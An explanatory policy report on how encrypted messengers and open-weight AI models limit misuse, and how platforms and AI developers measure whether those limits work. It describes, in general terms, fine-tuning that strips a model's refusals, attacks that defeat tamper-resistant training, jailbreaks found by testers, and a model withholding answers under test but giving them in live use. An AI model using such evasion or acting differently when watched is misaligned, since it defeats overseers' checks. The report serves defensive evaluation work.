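People who leave a restricted AI service may switch to an open-weight model, and people who leave a moderated platform may continue in an encrypted chat. In both cases, the company that would normally step in can't see what they are doing. But the two companies have lost different powers, so the measures still available to them differ.

An encrypted messenger such as WhatsApp still runs on its operator's servers. The operator can't read the messages, but it writes the app, delivers the messages, knows which account sent each one and can close that account. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these powers over a copy someone has downloaded.

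| | Encrypted messenger | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| See the content | Only what a user reports | No |
| See who is active and how much | Yes, if the operator keeps the data | No |
| Change the product later | Yes, by updating the app | Only by publishing a new model, which leaves old copies in use |
| Exclude a user | Yes | No |
| Time to act | Any time | Before release |

Controls on how content spreads still work in encrypted messaging if they don't depend on reading the content. A hosted model's classifiers, rate limits and account bans no longer apply once the weights are public.

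Encryption and open weights also protect people. Encryption hides messages from criminals who break into the operator's servers, from the operator's own staff and from governments that would punish a journalist's source. Open weights let a hospital use a model without sending patients' records to another company, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. Researchers can also work directly on such a model's internals, as they did in many of the studies of unlearning. A measure that removes these benefits has to prevent enough harm to make up for their loss.

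### Moderate messages without reading them

The operator of an encrypted service can still act on reports from the people who receive messages, but it needs to know that a reported message is genuine. Facebook introduced a method for this, called message franking, when it added encrypted chats to Messenger in 2016. It works roughly like this:

1. The sender's app picks a random key and uses it to calculate a code from the message. The code reveals nothing about the message, and nobody can find a second message that fits it.
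2. The app encrypts the message and the key together, so that only the recipient can read them, and sends the code alongside.
3. The operator stamps the code with the time and the names of the two accounts, using a secret key of its own, and passes everything on.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it fits the code. If it doesn't, the app rejects the message.
5. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends the operator the message, its key, the code and the stamp. The operator checks that they fit together.

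The recipient can't invent an insult and blame someone else for it, and the sender can't deny sending a real one. Messages that nobody reports stay private. Only the operator can check the stamp, so someone who leaks a chat can't use it to prove to the public that the chat is real. The details are easy to get wrong, though. In 2018 cryptographers showed that a sender could use Messenger to deliver an abusive picture that wouldn't appear in the recipient's report, and Facebook fixed the fault.

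Operators can also detect misuse from how accounts behave. In a 2019 white paper, WhatsApp said it banned over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging, more than three-quarters of them without a recent user report. One obvious case it gave was an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after signing up. Such signals catch spammers, but two people who exchange abuse images behave much like any other pair of friends. Records of who writes to whom are also themselves sensitive, and a service that keeps almost none, such as Signal, can't use them this way.

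Finally, the operator can build limits into the app, such as WhatsApp's forwarding limits, described earlier. An app can also stop strangers from adding a child to a group. Apple's Communication Safety feature checks pictures on a child's device, blurs nudity and shows a warning, without sending Apple the results.

None of these three methods transfers well to open-weight models. A person who asks a downloaded model for help with a crime is both the sender and the recipient, so nobody in the conversation has a reason to report it.

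### The dispute over scanning on the device

Apple's feature keeps its result on the device, but the disputed kind of device scanning, often called client-side scanning, reports what it finds to someone else. Software on the phone checks each picture or message before the app encrypts it, usually by comparing pictures with a list of hashes of known abuse images.

Its supporters can point to cases that reports and behaviour signals miss. Two offenders who swap pictures won't report each other, and a child may be too young or too frightened to report anyone. CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* says the Council, which represents EU governments, thinks voluntary detection helps identify victims, supports investigations and stops pictures from spreading further. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the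 head of the EU's police agency gave a similar warning in March 2026, when the law that permitted such detection was about to lapse.

Reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million in 2010 to over 23 million in 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*. These totals don't show how many children the police found as a result. The Council and Europol were also defending voluntary detection in general, much of which takes place on servers, so their arguments are less informative about what device scanning would add.

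On 1 December 2026, 594 scientists from 34 countries argued the opposing case in an open letter, which F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* summarises. They write that no system for detecting new abuse images or grooming has an error rate below a few per cent. Even 1% would be far too high. Suppose a messenger carries a billion pictures a day, and one in a million is an abuse image that isn't on any list. A scanner that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find 900 abuse images and flag about 10 million innocent pictures, or about 11,000 for each abuse image found. Some of the innocent pictures would be intimate ones teenagers had sent each other.

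A scanner that looks only for known pictures makes far fewer chance mistakes, but the scientists worry about deliberate attacks on it. They write that offenders can easily evade perceptual hashes such as PhotoDNA, and that an attacker could cause hundreds of thousands of people to be falsely accused. Scanning on the phone makes evasion even easier, because an offender can test altered pictures in private until one gets through.

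The scientists also expect governments to widen the search, for instance to memes that criticise them. The technology would do little to prevent this, since a hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows. Apple faced the same objections in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photos before uploading them to its cloud storage and alert its staff after about 30 matches. It dropped the plan the following year.

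The error rates alone make automatic reporting of new material very hard to defend. For known pictures, the choice depends on whether anyone could keep the list limited to child abuse, and on how many offenders would keep using an app with a scanner. Careless offenders might, and the police do catch such people. Determined offenders could move to a messenger without a scanner, while everyone else would still have the scanner on their phones.

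### Where the EU regulation stands

The European Commission proposed a permanent law in May 2022. As Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains, a national authority could have asked a court or an independent body to order a service, even an encrypted one, to scan for abuse images for up to 24 months or for grooming for up to 12 months. Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its version in 2023. In October 2025 the Danish presidency of the Council proposed dropping compulsory scanning orders.

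Meanwhile, a temporary law let companies scan voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, and a replacement adopted in July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the new law excludes end-to-end encrypted messages and so rules out device scanning, which the old law had allowed. A person must also confirm a suspected case before the company passes it to the authorities.

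The permanent law is still under negotiation. By June, the negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted content. In the remaining dispute, the Council wants to let services scan all users voluntarily, while Parliament wants to require scanning, but only of suspects, according to Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*. A sixth round of talks in late September brought no agreement on private chats, Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). In November, Parliament's negotiators still insisted that any search must target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

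The exclusion of encrypted messages is still provisional. According to F-News, it is unclear whether the Irish presidency's latest proposal could extend scanning to encrypted services through software on the device. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported on 2 December that the two sides still disagreed on important points and that civil-society organisations feared surveillance would expand. The next round was due on 8 December. A messaging company shouldn't yet assume that the final law will exclude device scanning.

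### Finish the safety work before publishing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs to test what the model could do after other people modify it. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for this purpose, notes that evaluators often check only the original model, which can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals, and fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken them by accident. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model have made such fine-tuning widely accessible.

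The developer therefore has to do several things in advance:

1. Have its own specialists remove the safeguards and make the model as dangerous as they can, under secure conditions.
2. Estimate the marginal risk of the result.
3. If the added risk is too high, filter the training data and try again, or offer the model only through its own servers.
4. Run it on those servers for a while before publishing the weights, because the developer can still correct a hosted model.

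OpenAI carried out the first two steps for its gpt-oss models in 2025. It fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still did worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its servers. OpenAI also judged that the fine-tuned model added little to what other open-weight models could do, which contributed to the decision to release. This is much better evidence than a test of refusals, but it only measures what one team achieved in 2025, and later techniques may make the same weights more capable.

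Tamper-resistant training is meant to make the first step fail. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. Tamirisa and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that their version withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, but other researchers found that small changes to the attack could defeat it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposed using simulated attacks on a larger scale.

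Tamper resistance also has to hold against everyone, because one person who breaks it can publish the result. If 200 skilled people try to remove a model's safeguards and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Until independent attackers have failed for a long time, a developer should assume that tamper resistance only makes misuse harder, and should base the release decision on what the model can do without its safeguards.

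### Ask the sites that host models

Someone who strips a model of its safeguards needs a place to publish it, and most people who want such a model need a place to find it. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied three sites that serve both groups, using cases mostly from 2018 to 2023.

Hugging Face, the largest general site, had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan, the model trained on far-right posts, when the model appeared in 2022. The chief executive first suggested keeping it up with more warnings and without its demo. Staff later blocked all downloads because they couldn't find a licence or access check that would limit the model to research.

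Hugging Face has since relied heavily on licences, which let the uploader forbid certain uses. In 2023 it removed a model that could sing in a copy of Xi Jinping's voice. It cited a licence clause in which the developers of an underlying project had banned religious and political activities. The removal suppressed what may have been legitimate satire. GitHub, a site for sharing software, received a similar request about Xi from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the tools worldwide.

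In 2021, GitHub deleted code that exploited flaws in Exchange, an e-mail product from its parent company, Microsoft. Security researchers protested, because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub then adopted a much narrower policy, which applies when attackers use its servers to deliver malicious software. In those cases, GitHub can block automated downloads while still letting people fetch the code by hand. This friction works because an active attack depends on those servers.

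Friction is less effective when someone needs to download a model only once. Hugging Face can turn off a model's demo or ask users for contact details, but Gorwa and Veale suspect that collecting details without verifying them is "friction theatre".

Civitai hosts image models that users have adapted to particular styles or people. In 2023 it banned sexual images of real people, but it sent new images to a human reviewer only if the uploader had marked the model as depicting a real person or a minor. Uploaders could therefore avoid this review by leaving the model unmarked. Civitai also offered a bounty system through which users could pay for a model of a specific person. Users who expected the new rules downloaded their favourites before the rules took effect.

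Gorwa and Veale distinguish three standards that a hosting site could apply: what the uploader intends, what misuse the site knows about, and what the model could do. The last would rule out almost any capable model if a site applied it to every upload. It makes sense for narrow functions with hardly any legitimate use, such as undressing people in photographs. EU law is moving toward this standard for child abuse images. Under a provisional directive, acquiring, possessing or distributing an AI system made to generate them would carry up to two years in prison, Punto Informatico reports. For most other models, a site can reasonably act on the uploader's stated purpose and on evidence of misuse, as long as it searches for that evidence rather than waiting for complaints.

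### Use the other intermediaries

Some sites won't cooperate, and much sexual deepfake material sits outside the largest platforms. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfakes, leaked pictures and similar material. They found results for 50 MEPs, including 46 women, or about one in six women MEPs.

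The headline figure of 50 MEPs covers several overlapping groups. For eight MEPs, all women, a manipulated sexual image was online. For 22, a page showed the person's biography or portrait next to a link to an undressing app. For 37, a search record remained, although the content was gone or may never have existed. Far fewer than 50 MEPs therefore had a confirmed image, but the search would have missed any image that didn't carry the person's name.

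Shultz and colleagues blame gaps in the DSA. These sites are too small for its duty to assess systemic risks, and they are often abroad. They only have to respond to notices, so the victim has to find the image first, and the DSA sets no fixed deadline for removal. Even Google, which has the stricter duties, still showed results for ten MEPs from a site that authorities had seized nearly four months earlier.

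Other companies can sometimes act where the site won't:

| Company | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| App store | Installation of an undressing app | Websites, and apps that people install directly |
| Payment firm | The income of a paid service | Free tools and cryptocurrency |
| Search engine | Visitors who search for a name | Visitors who already know the address |
| Web host or domain registrar | The whole site | The same site at a new address |
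| Cloud provider | A customer who runs a harmful service on its computers | Models that people run at home |

Shultz and colleagues want the EU to require app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars to check whom they serve, and to require search engines to drop a domain once authorities have seized it. The second proposal is easy to support because the authorities have already made the decision. Payment firms can also have a large effect on a business that needs income. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws. Its own rules had left the problem largely in place for the previous two years.

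However, a registrar can only switch off a whole domain, and a payment firm worried about its reputation may drop lawful sex workers and artists along with the abusers. Neither is used to hearing appeals. Gorwa and Veale add that a determined site can move to the Tor network, which hides where a service runs. It would lose casual visitors but keep the most committed ones. A duty on intermediaries should therefore focus on services whose main purpose is the abuse, and should include notice and a way to object.

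Cloud providers have less influence over open-weight models than their size suggests. They can suspend a customer after a complaint and would notice a huge training run. But fine-tuning a small model takes so little compute that it looks like any other small job.

### Defend where the harm would happen

When nobody can stop the use of a model, others can still limit the damage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call this adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the expected harm from a capability that has already spread. They argue that controlling who develops and receives AI becomes less practical as the number of developers grows, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses.

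Adaptive measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. For the earlier rumour about polling hours, a country could make it a crime to deceive voters about the vote, send every voter the correct closing time, and keep polling stations open later if many people believed it. All three work whether the rumour came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a person.

For biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily. In the earlier bioweapon example, the model raised expected deaths from 500 to 1,500 a year. Screening that stopped half of the attempts would prevent 750 of these deaths, including 250 that no AI safeguard could prevent because they would occur even without the model.

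Buyers can avoid screening by finding a DNA supplier that doesn't do it, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on site. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many toxins whose sequences AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers pay for screening but everyone benefits, so governments will probably have to require it.

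In software, the equivalent defence is to install fixes faster than attackers can exploit them. Suppose 1,000 computers install a fix at a steady rate over 30 days, and attackers need 14 days to turn the published fix into an attack. The computers are then exposed for a combined total of about 4,300 days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' time to two days, the total rises to about 13,100. If the computers also install the fix over three days instead of 30, the total falls to about 170. For computers that can update quickly, faster updates can therefore more than offset the advantage the model gives attackers. A hospital scanner that can't update quickly needs other protection, such as a separate network.

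Sexual deepfakes have no comparable defence, because much of the harm happens when someone makes the image. The remaining remedies are quick removal, a way to sue, and help that doesn't require the victim to search 200 websites for her own name. For this harm, blocking the function that makes the images, in apps and on hosting sites, is still worth the effort, even though some people will get round it.

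## Check whether the measure works

Almost any measure lets some harm through, so whoever runs it has to find out how much harm it prevented and how much remains. Platforms can estimate both fairly well for common violations, because they can check a sample of the billions of posts people view. AI developers can do much the same for fraud or spam. For a rare disaster, they have to test the safeguards and argue from the results that they would work.

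### Count views instead of removals

The best single measure of what a platform has missed is prevalence:

Prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company labels a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram and publishes the result as a range. Meta counts views rather than posts because a post may reach a million people or nobody.

Suppose reviewers check 10,000 randomly chosen views and find 20 that show violating content. The estimate is 0.20%, with a standard error of √(0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.045 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 0.11% to 0.29%. If next month's sample gives 0.15%, the fall could easily be due to chance. A range as narrow as 0.18% to 0.20%, which Meta uses as an example, would require about 730,000 randomly chosen views.

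Platforms can save work by sampling risky content more heavily and correcting for it. Suppose software rates 2% of views as high-risk, and 9% of those show violations, compared with 0.02% of the rest. Reviewers who check 5,000 views from each group will find about 451 violations. Weighting each group by its share of all views gives 0.02 × 9% + 0.98 × 0.02%. The estimate is again 0.20%, but the interval narrows to roughly 0.16% to 0.24%.

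*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures prevalence every day, using a language model to label a sample of content. In three policy areas, using risk scores to choose the sample increased its share of violations 6- to 11-fold. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports is a poor substitute for measuring prevalence.

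Small labelling errors matter when violations are rare. If reviewers recognise 90% of violations but wrongly mark one harmless view in 1,000, a true prevalence of 0.20% comes out as 0.28%. Dobi and colleagues give the correction:

True prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In late 2025, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. An auditor should therefore check for labelling changes before accepting any trend.

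The number of removed posts is much less informative. Suppose users post 10,000 scams in one month and a platform removes 8,000. The next month they post 20,000 and it removes 12,000. Removals have risen by half, but the number left up has quadrupled from 2,000 to 8,000. Removals can also rise because a rule became stricter or because the platform removed more posts by mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), removals fell in many policy areas in early 2025 while prevalence stayed about level in most of them, although the prevalence of bullying and graphic violence rose slightly on Facebook.

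The proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before anyone reported them, has a similar fault. Meta's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but the company acknowledges in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

Prevalence needs to be reported alongside a measure of wrongful removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Meta has also said that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of enforcement actions and the second is a share of everything people post.

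Prevalence counts every view as equally harmful, which is wrong for sexual deepfakes. Meta's figures leave out private messages. Prevalence also doesn't show why a figure changed. The prevalence of graphic violence rose by 0.05 percentage points on both of Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, which the company attributes to world events. Meta would need a comparison group to find out whether its enforcement was still helping.

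### Leave a random group out

In a holdout, a company randomly exempts a small group of users or posts from a measure and compares that group with the rest. Suppose violating content gets 0.30% of views in the holdout group and 0.20% elsewhere. The measure is then preventing a third of the exposure. If a war raises the two figures to 0.45% and 0.25%, prevalence has risen, but the measure is preventing twice as much exposure as before (0.20 percentage points instead of 0.10).

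Meta temporarily exempts a small part of the violating content it finds from enforcement, which it calls a holdout. The March 2026 version of Meta's *Integrity holdouts* allows a delay of up to 28 days, while an undated copy from Meta allows seven. Meta never includes child exploitation or other severe violations. Even seven days is long enough for many posts to get most of their views, so the method is defensible only for mild harms. Unlike the volunteers in the 2020 election experiments, the people who see these posts may not know about the test.

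Holdouts can also make measures that slow sharing look less effective than they are. If WhatsApp exempted 1% of users from its forwarding limit, those users would still receive fewer rumours, because the limit would apply to nearly all their contacts. An internal Facebook plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, has this weakness. It proposed a month-long test of reshare limits and other changes on 3% of users in at-risk countries, with 1% as a control group. Assigning whole regions or separate communities to each condition would reduce the problem.

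### Let outsiders look at the data

Outsiders can sometimes test a measure without the platform's help. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions against groups and websites* examined sites and groups that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught sharing falsehoods. Engagement per post fell significantly after a second false link, which suggests Facebook was applying its policy. But engagement is only a rough guide to views, which Facebook can count directly.

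Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers ask the largest services directly for data that is already public, or apply through a national regulator for data that isn't. X accepted only 4.7% of requests for public data, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give one group free access for research on the Hungarian elections. In July X promised free access and faster decisions for researchers generally, but Samuel (2026) argues in *X's Data Access Remedies* that only new applications will show whether X keeps the promise.

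The second route opened fully in October 2025. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a 2026 law firm note, reported that the Irish regulator, which oversees most of these services, had not yet used its power to order access. The evidence on whether platforms' measures work therefore still comes mostly from the platforms. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) lists the measures they report but declines to call any of them good practice.

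### Attack the safeguards

A developer can't wait for a weapon to be built before it checks its safeguards, so it pays people to break them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a way to measure the effort this takes:

1. Experts write a set of requests that someone planning the harm would need to make.
2. Testers try to get the answers. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the model without safeguards.
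3. The developer records how many answers each tester gets and how long it takes.
4. A second team measures how long a banned user would need to get a new account. The developer adds this time whenever a tester would have been banned.

The result is an estimate of how many days of work the safeguards add. This is a better indicator of real misuse than the percentage of attacks they block. However, the test requests may not cover every route to the harm, and testers can't legally buy a stolen identity, as a real attacker might.

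A small team can also miss jailbreaks that a large number of users would find. If each person who looks has a one-in-1,000 chance of discovering a particular jailbreak, 50 testers have a 5% chance of finding it, while 10,000 users are almost certain to. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, help close this gap by continuing the search after release. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets once they are cheap enough for a novice, and retrain the safeguards every day on the jailbreaks it collects. A lack of reports may mean that the safeguards are strong or that the reward is too low.

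### Sample real conversations

Counting banned accounts has the same fault as counting removed posts. To estimate what its classifiers miss, a developer has to sample the conversations they let through. This works for common misuse, but if one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of a million contains only about ten dangerous ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 18. Reading a million private conversations is also a serious intrusion, even if software does it. Sampling more heavily from conversations that a risk model scores as risky helps, but it finds few of the dangerous ones with low scores.

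Monitoring also misses customers whose data the developer has agreed not to keep, and everyone who runs an open-weight model. Investigating individual cases is still useful because one confirmed case can reveal a method that no tester had tried.

### Test whether a model helps people

None of these methods shows how much a model helps someone who does get an answer. According to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a human uplift trial measures this by comparing people who use a model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

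*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what was then the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

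The main test was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and so few people succeeded that the data are consistent with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. The trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the success rate observed without models.

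They then pooled the results of all five tasks, which they hadn't planned to do, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further through 21 of 22 monitored steps. These results suggest a modest benefit, but there may be none. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

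The earlier bioweapon example assumed that a model tripled a novice's chance of success and so added 1,000 expected deaths a year. If the trial's ratio applied to a whole attempt, which can't be established from the trial, the model would add about 210 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 130 fewer deaths to 810 more. The case for a safeguard therefore depends heavily on which estimate is used.

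These numbers are for novices who had four hours of training in using models that the companies have since replaced. GPT-5 became available only partway through the trial, and two-fifths of the participants given models never uploaded a picture for advice. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial didn't test whether participants could obtain them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. A developer shouldn't use this trial to justify weaker safeguards on a 2026 model.

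### Don't count quiet years as proof

Developers may be tempted to point out that nobody has yet used their model to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of one is p a year, the chance of seeing none is:

Chance of no disaster = (1 − p)^years

| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of three quiet years | Quiet years needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | About 29 |
| 1% | 97% | About 300 |
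| 0.1% | 99.7% | About 3,000 |

Three quiet years rule out, at that level of confidence, only a yearly chance above 63%.

In the bioweapon example, the model creates a 1% chance of disaster each year without safeguards and a 0.25% chance with them. If a manager initially thinks the safeguards are equally likely to work or do nothing, three years without a disaster should raise their confidence that the safeguards work from 50% to only 50.6%. By contrast, a platform can get thousands of observations at once by sampling views. If reviewers find no terrorist propaganda in 10,000 random views, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 0.03% of views.

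### Join the evidence in a safety case

No single test is enough to show whether a measure works, so some developers and researchers propose writing a safety case. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A developer can argue that a model is not capable of serious harm or, if it is, that the safeguards keep the risk low.

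The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for the second kind of argument. The developer says what the safeguards must prevent and by whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans further checks after release, and justifies the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues apply these steps to a hypothetical developer. They estimate:

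Added risk = expected harm with the safeguarded model − expected harm without the model

(Their printed formula for the risk without the model uses the success rate with an unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

The developer uses the testers' results to estimate how much time the safeguards add, and from that how much harm they prevent. Suppose a novice in the bioweapon example needs 200 answers and can get ten a day, so the work takes 20 days. If getting round the safeguards adds half a day per answer, the work takes 120 days. If three-quarters of the novices would give up before then and gain nothing from the model, the added deaths fall from 1,000 a year to 250. The developer compares this with a limit it set in advance, such as 300.

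A published jailbreak could remove the delay overnight. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit after a jailbreak was published, because novices needed time to use it. The developer in their example promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough. Both periods depend on invented inputs, and the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few answers from the model.

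Each part of the case can fail in a way that someone can observe:

| Claim | What would show that it has failed |
|---|---|
| The model adds serious risk by only one route | Capability tests find another route |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Monitoring finds dangerous requests of a kind the set left out |
| The tested safeguards match the live ones | One app or API reaches the model without them |
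| Testers are better at this than novices | A novice finds a general jailbreak that they missed |
| Bans cost attackers time | Verified accounts are cheap to buy |
| The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | It gives answers in live use that it withheld under test |
| The developer can correct a problem within a month | A practice exercise or real fix takes six weeks |

If any of these claims fails, the conclusion no longer follows until the developer replaces the evidence or restricts the model. Modest doubts about each claim also add up. If the seven are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 70%.

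Many of the inputs are expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call their risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A regulator can use it to see which judgement the conclusion depends on. For example, someone who thinks half the novices would persist for 120 days can enter that figure and get 500 deaths, well above the limit.

### Decide in advance what will trigger a rollback

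A company under pressure to keep a product running can explain away almost any bad result. Before launch, it should therefore write down which results would count as failure and name someone with the authority to act on them.

| Measure | Sign of failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Removal or demotion | The holdout group sees no more violating content than other users, or precision drops | Restore the previous classifier or threshold, and reinstate posts removed by mistake |
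| Label | People share labelled posts as much as similar posts in a holdout, or labels arrive after most views | Redesign the label, and demote doubtful posts until it appears |
| Friction or rate limit | People repeat the action or use several accounts | Count linked accounts together, or drop the limit if it only hinders honest users |
| Refusal training or classifier | One jailbreak works on most dangerous questions, or refusals jump in one profession | Fix the jailbreak or restrict the affected feature; for excess refusals, return to the last version that passed its tests |
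| Tiered access | A vetted account takes part in an attack | Suspend it, recheck similar approvals and pause admissions |
| Knowledge removal | Cheap fine-tuning or a search tool restores the knowledge | Restrict those functions on a hosted model; for published weights, warn suppliers and others who can block later steps |
| Weight protection | Someone copies the weights without permission | Cut off access, and plan for a model without safeguards |
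| Withheld release | The model causes an incident inside the company | Stop internal use too |

When a measure hurts innocent users, the simplest response is to roll it back. Meta did this in early 2025, when it switched off automated systems that were making too many mistakes and worked on improving them. An AI developer that switched off a weapons classifier would leave the model unprotected, so it needs an earlier version of the classifier ready or has to suspend the feature the classifier protects. If the model itself is at fault, the developer can send users to an older model.

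### What developers can borrow from platforms

Sampling also works well for measuring common misuse of hosted models. A provider could publish the estimated share of conversations in which its model helps with fraud, with an uncertainty interval and an error rate for the labels, much as Meta does for nudity.

Independent audits can also be used for AI models, but an auditor needs to do more than check the arithmetic. An outside firm examined Meta's figures for late 2021 and concluded that they were fairly stated under specified criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). That is useful assurance about the figures, but it doesn't establish that the criteria measure the harm. For a model, the auditor should attack the live product with its safeguards on. AISI considers repeated evaluations essential because both models and attacks change.

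Researcher access is harder to carry over from platforms to chatbots, because chatbot conversations are private, while most platform posts are public. ChatGPT's designation as a search engine brings it under Article 40, but Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the law has no separate category for large AI services. Researchers will probably have to request data through the regulator and analyse it on secure computers, with names removed. Developers could also give researchers test accounts, and not ban them for trying to break the safeguards.

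AI developers can use holdouts only for mild harms. A developer could randomly leave a warning off some answers about household cleaners and see whether people ask different follow-up questions. It can't do the same with safeguards against biological weapons. In the bioweapon example, leaving 1% of users unprotected would add 7.5 expected deaths a year, but an attack helped by the model would come from that group only about once in 10,000 years, too rarely to show whether the safeguards work. An uplift trial with a harmless virus allows a similar random comparison without that risk.

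## Set the measures against Article 35 and the Code of Practice

In the EU, the largest platforms and the developers of the most capable AI models have to justify their mitigations to a regulator. Article 35(1) of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) lists eleven types of measure for very large platforms and search engines, lettered (a) to (k). Measure 5.1 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives eight examples of safety measures. Commitment 6 adds security duties, and Measure 4.2 governs whether a company may go ahead with a model.

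Working through either list isn't enough to comply. Article 35 says that measures "may include" the eleven types, and Measure 5.1 presents its eight items as examples. Each company chooses measures that suit its own risks and must defend its choice. Commitment 6 and Measure 4.2 are firmer, because every company that signs the chapter promises to follow them.

### The two lists side by side

| Article 35(1) of the DSA | Code of Practice | Match |
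|---|---|---|
| (d) Test and adapt algorithms, including recommender systems | 5.1(3) Change the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse | Close, except for recommender systems |
| (c) Improve moderation, including the handling of notices | 5.1(2) Monitor and filter inputs and outputs | Close, except for notices |
| (f) Strengthen internal processes, testing, documentation and supervision | Commitments 1 and 7: a written framework and a report on each model | Close |
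| (b) Change the terms of use and their enforcement | 4.2 Adjust licences or usage restrictions | Loose |
| (a) Change the service's design, features or interface | 5.1(4) Open access in stages, for example to vetted users first | Loose |
| (h) Cooperate with other platforms and search engines | 5.1(5) Offer tools that others can use; 5.1(7) help AI agents interact safely | Loose |
| (e) Change how advertisements appear | – | None |
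| (g) Work with trusted flaggers and carry out dispute rulings | – | None |
| (i) Give users more information | – | None |
| (j) Protect children, for example by checking ages | – | None |
| (k) Mark deepfakes prominently | – | None in the Code, but the AI Act has its own marking duties |
| – | 5.1(1) Filter the training data | None |
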